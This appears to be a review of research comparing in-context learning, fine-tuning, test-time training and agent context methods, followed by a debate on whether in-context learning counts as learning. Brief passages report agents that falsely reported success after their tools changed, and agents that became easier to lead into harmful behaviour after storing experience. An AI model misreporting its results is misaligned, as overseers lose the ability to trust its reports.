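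In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) objected to a different set of unequal comparisons. Earlier studies had reported that in-context learning held up better than fine-tuning under distribution shift, but most had compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models hundreds of times smaller. Mosbach and colleagues used the same seven OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights, for both methods. In the main experiment, they gave each method 16 examples and repeated the test with ten random draws.

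One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test for shortcuts used pairs that share most of their words, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly label the second as following from the first.

In-context learning and fine-tuning did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On the trick sentences, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 points higher in the models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights, and the two methods were nearly equal at 30 billion. Both methods were unstable. Fine-tuning also depended on when the researchers stopped the training. Smaller models did well on the trick sentences only if the researchers used such sentences to choose the stopping point, though in one test 50 of them were enough.

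### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to in-context learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They invented facts that no model could have seen in training, and either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put them in its prompt. The prompts mostly contained plain statements instead of demonstrations, so these experiments test how flexibly a model uses information in its prompt.

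One dataset, built by other researchers, describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence might state that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model sees the description and picks from four names. Training sentences about the tested celebrities always put the name first, so the model has to reverse what it learned.

With all the sentences in its prompt, Gemini was almost always right. Without them, it scored near the 25% expected by chance with four options. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero. The training set also contained other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose those names. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias that training created as well as a failure to reverse the facts. If none of the four names had come after its description in training, the model would probably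 have scored closer to 25%.

The other tests showed smaller differences.

| Test | In-context learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Better, but by less than with the celebrities | Worse |
| Drawing a conclusion from two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Much better | Above chance |
| Reversals and deductions in a web of facts about 110 categories | Moderately better | Above chance, even on reversals |
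| Inferences about a category from a single fact | Barely better | Poor |

Fine-tuned models may have gotten some reversals right in the web of facts because related facts let them reach the answer another way. If the training text states that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can associate eagles with birds without reversing either statement.

In-context learning also had weaknesses. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, its accuracy dropped considerably. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer prompts caused interference. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with in-context learning than with fine-tuning on some tests, including the deductions. When the task was to apply an invented mathematical procedure, in-context learning did better than fine-tuning with few examples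 but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

Lampinen and colleagues also used in-context learning to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then gave it the full training set and asked it to spell out what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities and better on many other tests. The reasoning happens only once, before training, and the fine-tuned model needs no documents in its prompt, but it would presumably learn any false inferences too.

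### A comparison on artificial languages

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on meaningless strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars. They used the same strings for both methods and gave no instructions. They tested 18 open base models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights.

A model counts as having learned the language if it gives grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The score is the chance that it gives a random grammatical string a higher probability than a random faulty one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect learner scores 1.

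Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. Results for in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average for a model family ranged from 0.78 for Qwen2.5 to 0.59 for the Llama 3 models, and Llama-2-7B did better than the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Given the same number of strings, most models did better with fine-tuning, though a few did nearly as well with in-context learning. Changing the symbols also affected in-context learning more than fine-tuning. In-context learning did worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in training, so it may work poorly when labels are obscure internal codes.

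Ghosh and colleagues then changed some grammar rules and found that the two methods did about equally well on strings from the altered languages. This is weak evidence about distribution shift, because a learner that had mastered the original grammar would have no reason to accept strings that follow a different one.

| Comparison | Same model for both methods? | Same amount of data? | Better method |
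|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | Fine-tuning |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Level on ordinary inputs, fine-tuning often ahead on trick sentences |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | In-context learning, for reversals and deductions |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning on the language taught, level on altered ones |

The last two results can be reconciled. A model with a fact in its prompt can use it in either direction, whereas fine-tuning mainly makes the continuations in the training text more likely. Fine-tuning therefore helps when test inputs share a narrow pattern with the training data, but is weaker when users ask about a fact in unexpected ways.

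### Training with demonstrations in the prompt

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's use of demonstrations, so a developer who finds a mistake after training may not be able to fix it by adding a corrected example to the prompt. One remedy is to include demonstrations during the fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raises log p(y | x) for each training pair. The alternative raises

log p(y | C, x)

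where C is a handful of other labelled pairs placed before x.

*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that the result depends on how the developer picks C. The researchers trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights to translate English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German, using up to five demonstrations. With two test sets per language, this gave 32 combinations of model, language and test set. They also tried database queries and a task that turns requests in several languages into structured commands.

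Models trained with randomly chosen demonstrations learned to ignore them, because random demonstrations seldom help with a new sentence. The models' accuracy barely changed however closely a demonstration resembled the new sentence, and when the match was close, it was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Models trained always with the most similar demonstrations used them, but in most settings did worse on sentences with no close match. They also copied more than the other models. To measure copying, the researchers shuffled the translations so that none belonged to its source sentence, then checked whether the output resembled a translation attached to an unrelated sentence. Such shuffled prompts never occur in normal use, so the test shows a tendency to copy but doesn't measure how often a user would see it.

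The third recipe mixes the two in proportions set by a parameter p. With p = 0.4, 60% of the training prompts have random demonstrations, 20% have only similar ones, and 20% have mostly random ones with one that is likely to be similar. Some prompts also include a paraphrase of the new sentence with its correct translation. The resulting models did well both with and without close matches, and results remained good for p between 0.1 and 0.5.

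Part of that success comes from how the models were tested. Some test prompts also contained a paraphrase with the correct translation, so the models had practised this situation in training and could answer correctly by copying the right line. Without paraphrases in training, accuracy on close matches fell. The broader result still fits the experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to use their prompts only when the training prompts contained something useful. Malu and colleagues did not test classification or long prompts.

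### Updating the weights on the demonstrations

Test-time training combines the methods in the other direction. The model receives a few demonstrations, trains on them briefly, answers, and then discards the change to its weights. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, built the training data by hiding one demonstration at a time. From three demonstrations A, B and C, they made three practice problems:

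```
given B and C, predict the output of A
given A and C, predict the output of B
given A and B, predict the output of C
```

They also shuffled the order of the demonstrations to create more training problems and trained only a small set of added weights for each task.

Their main test was ARC, a collection of puzzles in which two to seven pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. A model with 1 billion weights, which they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, solved 5% of 80 tasks without test-time training and 29% with it. On the full set of 400 tasks, a model with 8 billion weights went from 18.3% to 47.1%. The full system also solved rotated and reflected versions of each puzzle and took a vote among the answers, so the weight updates may not account for the whole gain. Weight updates are also not the only way to score highly, since the paper lists 82.8% for OpenAI's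 reasoning model o3.

The contributions are easier to tell apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult language tasks. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B ten demonstrations per task and averaged the results over five random draws.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.9 |
| Ten demonstrations in the prompt | 50.5 |
| Training on each input-output pair separately | 51.5 |
| Test-time training on one order of the demonstrations | 55.7 |
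| Test-time training on shuffled orders | 57.8 |

Training on ten isolated pairs added only one point to ordinary prompting. Most of the gain came from practising in-context learning on this task, and shuffling added another two points. Twelve tasks improved by at least 2 points and two got worse by at least 2. One of those two, evaluating true-or-false expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that test-time training helps with unfamiliar patterns more than with step-by-step calculation. Test-time training also requires access to the weights and a separate training run for every new task.

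### Agents that rewrite their own context

An agent is a model that does a task by taking actions, such as calling a program and reading the result. Many developers now adapt agents by having a model write down lessons from earlier attempts and adding these notes to later prompts. Like in-context learning, this leaves the weights fixed, but the prompt contains more advice than demonstrations.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ACE. The model attempts a task, reviews what went right or wrong, and adds short entries to a list of advice. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the model. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and on two finance datasets. GEPA, an older method, repeatedly rewrites the instructions after reading failed attempts.

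| Method | AppWorld average (%) | Finance average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Demonstrations, as many as fit | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, with the correct answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, without the correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

ACE needs a reliable sign of success. On AppWorld, a program either runs or fails, so the model can judge its attempts without being told the answers. Labelling terms in financial documents gives no such sign. When ACE updated its advice during the test without access to the correct answers, accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

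The method adds entries one by one because rewriting all the notes at once can destroy them. In one run of an earlier method, the model condensed 18,282 tokens of advice into 122 in a single step. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, by a different group, tested ACE, GEPA and a third method on models with about 8 billion weights and found much less benefit. Zhang and colleagues compared the best of the three methods with the better of their two simple prompts, the step-by-step instruction and the three worked solutions. The automatic method did significantly better in 5 of 15 combinations of model and task. On AppWorld, ACE raised one model's score by 4.4 points over its starting prompt and lowered another's by 3.5.

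More troublingly, on a benchmark of detailed instructions, ACE improved Qwen3-8B by more than 20 points on the examples used to select the context, but by only 0.6 points on new ones. The methods also helped less when a model failed in many different ways, probably because no short list of advice covers them all. Some gains were real but came from simple changes, such as teaching a model to put its answer where the scoring program would find it.

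Model size may partly explain the difference from the ACE results, since DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights. But the later study also tested GEPA and the third method on models of up to 235 billion weights, and larger size did not make them consistently useful.

### When experience becomes a liability

Notes that help on one set of tasks can hurt on the next. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to command-line tasks in two phases. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, then 195, and much of it was lessons named after individual tasks. Details of the first tasks appeared to have leaked into the prompt, and it transferred badly to later ones. This is overfitting, a common problem with fine-tuning, though here it occurs in readable text.

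More experience doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent whose notes were never consolidated improved at first as its memory grew, then did worse than an agent with no memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became easier to lead into harmful behaviour after storing experience from only harmless tasks, and that their safety did not recover with further experience.

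In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without telling them. Agents with experience of the old tools failed most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their earlier calls even when the tool's current description showed the change, and then reported success. Announcing the update barely helped. But where the documentation was incomplete, agents had succeeded before the change because of their experience, so deleting all memory isn't a solution.

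Training the experience into the weights would not avoid the underlying problem, which is that adapting to new tasks can erode earlier abilities. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes this happening whether the agent changes its notes, its stored skills, its workflow or its weights. Some developers change both prompts and weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), for example, uses GEPA to revise a set of prompts after every six steps of reward-based training of the weights.

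### Choosing a method

Neither method is more dependable in general. With a few dozen examples, prompting is the natural place to start, and test-time training is an option for open models on unusual tasks. For a narrow, stable task with hundreds of examples, the results on artificial languages favour fine-tuning, whose performance also varied less between models. If users will combine or reverse the information in unpredictable ways, it is safer to keep it in the prompt or to write out its implications before fine-tuning.

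A task that changes every week also suits a prompt, because the developer can delete an outdated demonstration in seconds. Removing one fact from the weights is much harder. For a task that stays the same for a year, the cost of resending the demonstrations adds up, and fine-tuning pays for itself after

queries = training cost / (cost per few-shot query − cost per fine-tuned query)

By Liu and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning makes up for its training computation after about 20 queries if GPT-3 processes the demonstrations afresh each time, and after nearly 800 if it caches them. These figures cover only computation, and they compare two very different models. Collecting examples and checking the trained model can easily cost more than the training itself, which cost $2.

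Both methods can fail when test inputs differ from the examples, so expecting a distribution shift is a reason to test either one more. One advantage of in-context learning is that a person can read the prompt and spot an outdated rule or a lopsided set of labels. But reading the prompt doesn't show whether the model follows it, and an agent's own report of success is poor evidence. The developer needs an outside check, such as known answers or a program that fails visibly.

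### A checklist for a few-shot prompt

1. Run the task without demonstrations too. Correct worked solutions made all five of Wang and colleagues' reasoning models less accurate.
2. Repeat the same prompt several times, then shuffle the demonstrations, and count how many individual answers change. A steady average can hide large changes on single prompts, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found.
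3. Try other demonstrations and other numbers of them. Choosing a different set moved accuracy slightly more than reordering did in Li and colleagues' tests, and the best number varies from one sequence to another.
4. Test at least 50 inputs that differ from the demonstrations in a way real inputs might. Fifty cases will expose a failure as large as Qwen2.5-32B's on edited film reviews but not a small one, because a score of 90% on 50 cases has a standard error of about 4 points.
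5. Include inputs that closely resemble a demonstration but need a different answer. A model that copies will get these wrong, and Malu and colleagues found that the tendency to copy depends on how a model was trained.
6. Read the wrong answers before changing the prompt. Some may be correct answers in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues found, and an instruction about the format may fix them.
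7. Keep a final set of examples that played no part in choosing the prompt. ACE's 20-point gain on one benchmark almost vanished on new examples.
8. Run the tests again whenever the model, the tools or the incoming data change, and compare the results with those of a prompt that has no stored experience. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, that comparison would have exposed a failure that the agents themselves reported as success.

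## Is recognising a known task a kind of learning?

A developer can run every test on that checklist without finding out whether her model learned the task from the demonstrations or during pretraining. Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "learning".

### Demonstrations as pointers to a known task

One view is that demonstrations only help a model locate a task it learned in training. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argues that this was often true of GPT-3, with translation as its main example. A few pairs of French and English sentences can't teach a model French, so it must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in training. If the pairs only show the model which task to do, a prompt that makes the task clear in another way should work just as well.

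They compared several prompts using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. The table gives results for the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tested.

| Prompt | Zero-shot | One demonstration | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the original GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the sentences | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
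| An introduction to a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | – | – |

Ten demonstrations added 9.2 points with the original format but only 0.1 with the simpler one, so the larger gain probably came from making up for an unclear prompt rather than from learning. However, the original paper reported 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, higher than any of the new zero-shot prompts scored, and Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test. Translation is also the kind of task that best suits their argument. They accepted that demonstrations can be the best way to specify other tasks, such as those that need an unusual format.

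The idea has since become standard, though it often appears alongside the rival view. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning both as learning to solve new problems and as activating knowledge from training.

### Why the difference may be one of degree

The usual reply is that all learning from a few examples selects among hypotheses the learner already favours. The four labelled strings in an earlier section fit a rule about zeros, a rule about length, and endless stranger rules, such as "label these four as shown and everything else 0". A learner with no prior preferences would have no reason to choose one of these rules over another. On this view, task recognition and task learning differ in how settled the learner's preferences are before the first demonstration.

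Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, assumed that training tasks form clusters of similar functions and derived the best possible prediction from a set of demonstrations. Each demonstration changes the probability of each cluster and moves the estimate within each cluster towards the function in the prompt. They call the process task retrieval when the change in cluster probabilities dominates and task learning when the change within clusters does.

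Suppose one cluster contains rules that multiply the input by about 1, and an equally common cluster contains rules that multiply it by about −1. Multipliers within a cluster have a variance of 0.1, and the model expects noise with a variance of 1 in the outputs. Every demonstration has the input 1 and the output 2. After k demonstrations, the estimate within a cluster centred on c is

(c + 0.1 × k × 2) / (1 + 0.1 × k)

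| Demonstrations | Probability of the cluster around 1 | Estimate within that cluster | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 97% | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90 | over 99.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

One demonstration makes it almost certain which cluster is right, but it takes 90 demonstrations to bring the estimate close to 2. Both changes follow from Bayes' rule, so the model never has to switch from recognising to learning.

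Lin and Lee saw a similar sequence in GPT-4 when the demonstrations followed an altered version of addition. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 50.7 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Altered addition | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 39.5 | 75.6 | 83.2 |

The first two demonstrations mostly led the model to a familiar but wrong task, and later ones led it away. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that GPT-4 performs the calculation, which applies to an ideal predictor of simple number functions.

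The theory also explains how a single demonstration can make a model perform worse. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of bananas. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it. Reynolds and McDonell may have seen something similar when one demonstration lowered the score in their test from 33.3 to 27.6. They thought the score dropped because the model treated the demonstration as part of a continuing story.

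Random labels are a harder test of the theory. If models gradually move from recognition to learning, they should eventually start fitting these labels and make more errors. Lin and Lee extended Min and colleagues' experiment beyond 32 demonstrations and found that errors began to rise.

### A rule made of familiar parts

A rule such as "reverse the word, then add its length" tests both views.

```
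stone: enots5
lamp: pmal4
garden:
```

The answer is "nedrag6". A language model's training data certainly includes reversed words and letter counts, but perhaps never this combination. Supporters of the location view can say that the model located two known operations, while opponents can say of the same answer that the model learned a new rule.

The demonstrations have to supply more information here than when they point to sentiment classification. If a model knew 100 operations, it could apply two in sequence in 10,000 ways, and the order matters, because adding the length before reversing would give "5enots". The words must also differ in length, or "add 5" would fit as well as "add the length".

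If "locating a task" includes finding any combination of known operations, the location view rules out very little. An article in The Gradient raises the related question of what a large model could do other than recombine if nothing were truly new to it. The view makes a risky prediction only if it is restricted to whole tasks seen in training, in which case a model should fail on new combinations of operations.

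Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, report evidence against that restricted version. They gave Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 a task from an experiment on people, in which each coloured animal has a position on a grid. The colour determines one coordinate and the animal determines the other. The prompt contained nine of the 25 combinations, for example every red animal and every colour of cat. To place a blue dog, the model had to take one coordinate from the blue cat and the other from the red dog.

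Both models did well on the 16 missing combinations. The positions were arbitrary, so the models could not have known them from training. They did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that each coordinate depended on colour and animal together. The models could therefore learn a new rule, but they favoured simple ones, as the difference-of-degree view predicts.

### Four criteria for learning

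Arguments over the word "learning" tend to rely on one of four criteria.

| Criterion | Does in-context learning meet it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement with examples | On many tasks | Random labels can also raise scores |
| Success on new inputs | On some tasks, less reliably on unfamiliar inputs | How different must the inputs be? |
| A lasting change | Only while the demonstrations stay in the prompt | Is the learner the network or the whole application? |
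| The right mechanism | Not if the weights must change | Why should one mechanism define learning? |

Improved performance is too easy a standard for learning, because demonstrations can raise a score just by showing the answer format. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use an even broader definition. They count any use of earlier text that lowers the error on later predictions, if the model learned to use text that way across many sequences. Choosing a plural verb after a plural noun qualifies. They concede that the definition may seem too broad to be meaningful. In its defence, they expect most people to agree that a model is learning when it reads a truly novel definition and uses it to answer questions correctly. They see only a small step from there to working out what a pronoun refers to.

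The step is larger than they suggest, since the definition gives the model new information about a word, while the pronoun may only require a familiar grammatical habit. But their proposal replaces a yes-or-no question with three that researchers can test: whether the model can acquire something new, whether it can do so from different kinds of prompt, and whether it can apply the result flexibly. For the word-reversing rule, researchers would test the model with an instruction as well as demonstrations, then have it state the rule or apply it to numbers, so that 472 becomes 2743.

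De Wynter defines learning as generalisation, judged by success on new inputs. This definition applies equally to people, fine-tuned models and prompted models, because it does not assume where the learner stores what it has learned.

Psychologists often add that learning must last. *Learning in Plants*, a review of research on plant behaviour, excludes temporary fluctuations from its definition of learning, and *Learning versus performance* (2015) describes long-term learning as a relatively permanent change. By that standard, a model that loses a rule when its prompt ends has not learned it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this loss to amnesia, but it also describes training itself as in-context learning, with the entire training text as the context. On this account, the two processes differ in how quickly they change the network's state and how long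 the changes last. An application that stores its demonstrations and resends them with every query will keep following the rule, although the network alone would not.

Sewon Min's definition of learning requires changes to the weights, which rules out in-context learning. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, consider definitions based only on connection weights too narrow to use across disciplines. They also reject definitions based only on behaviour, because someone can learn a fact without showing it. Under their definition, a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change in a way that alters what it can do and how it reacts to that information. In-context learning qualifies if temporary activations count as properties of the system. The definition doesn't say how long the change must last, so it leaves the main dispute unresolved.

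### What "pattern matching" rules out

Critics often call in-context learning mere pattern matching, which means little unless they specify what would refute it. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines the term precisely. Two pieces of input are interchangeable if swapping one for the other has never changed the output in the observed cases. A learner matches patterns when it predicts the output for a new input by reaching that input from an observed one through such swaps. The inputs it can reach this way are the coverage of its data, and reliable success outside coverage would require some other mechanism.

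Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial two-step rules stayed at chance accuracy outside coverage, about 2%, however long they trained. No learner could have done better, because each step was a random table and a missing entry could not be inferred. Inside coverage, one shared context was enough in principle to justify a swap, but the models did much better with several.

The grid task shows why matching patterns and learning can be the same thing. A red cat and a red dog share the coordinate that depends on colour, so swapping the animals appears to leave that coordinate unchanged. The blue dog should then have the same colour coordinate as the blue cat. If each coordinate counts as a separate output, all 16 missing combinations lie within coverage. By this definition, people who solve the task this way are also matching patterns, although they have plainly learned something.

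The word-reversing rule is different, since no swap supported by "stone" and "lamp" leads to "garden". Success on it would go beyond matching patterns in the prompt, although the definition strictly covers only inputs of fixed length. "Garden" might still be within the coverage of the training text, which is too large for anyone to check this way. A critic therefore needs to say whether the patterns must come from the prompt or from all of training.

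Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) are more moderate sceptics. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, they argue that demonstrations direct a model to relevant knowledge from training, from which it then extrapolates. They accept that this goes beyond repeating likely text. Given one definition of the invented phrase "winking at pringles" as indulging in frivolity, models could interpret new uses of it. The base model Llama 3 70B, shown that 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, gave 12 for 8 + 3, which follows the pattern of adding one to the correct sum. But Bonial and colleagues deny that models can work out for themselves how to apply knowledge in a new setting, because the person who chose the examples has already identified the rule. By that reasoning, a pupil who learns from a teacher's well-chosen examples hasn't shown this ability either.

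Bonial and colleagues say their account would be incomplete if a model kept succeeding at such applications when the prompt ruled out reliance on training. That condition may be impossible to meet, since even an invented rule uses familiar operations. They also treat success with flipped labels as a sign of pattern completion, and failure on unusual versions of familiar tasks as a sign of dependence on training, so their account fits either result. Some of their evidence of failure is also old. On a test of recognising social blunders, they compare children's score of 0.82 with 0.4 for Flan-T5, a family of models from 2022.

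### Unstable answers and missing abilities

Learning can take place even when performance is poor or unstable. *Learning versus performance* describes performance during training as an unreliable guide to long-term learning, and research on animals and motor skills found that learning can occur without any visible change in behaviour. Conversely, a model may do well on a standard test by drawing on what it already knows, so Bonial and colleagues distinguish ability from task competence. They recommend unusual versions of a task for measuring ability, and ordinary test sets when the goal is realistic performance.

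People are also sensitive to the order of examples. In the original grid experiment, 47 of 58 participants generalised when related examples came together, compared with 36 of 60 when the examples were shuffled. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also did better with grouped examples. But grouping doesn't always help people. According to *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, mixing categories often makes it easier to tell similar ones apart, while grouping can help people find a feature that a category's members share. The effect of grouping may vary by task for language models too, since grouping bank and travel requests by label sharply reduced accuracy in Bertsch and colleagues' tests.

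The comparison is limited because a participant sees examples one at a time and may forget the early ones, whereas a transformer can attend to all of them when it answers. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) trained 530 people and small transformers on a task that either memory or a rule could solve. Both used the rule after varied training and relied on memory after repetitive training. People's accuracy on new images was 85.7% after the most varied training and 17.0% after the most repetitive. But only people benefited from seeing varied examples early. The experiment changed the order of training examples, not the order of demonstrations in a prompt.

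Sensitivity to order therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it may partly come from learning, because format and order can be clues to the task in ordinary text. But an order effect can also be a failure to learn, as it probably was for many of the 24 people who didn't generalise from shuffled examples. Researchers can investigate by asking the model to state the rule under an order that produces wrong answers. If it writes "reverse the word, then add its length" but answers "nedrag5", it has identified the rule and miscounted the letters.
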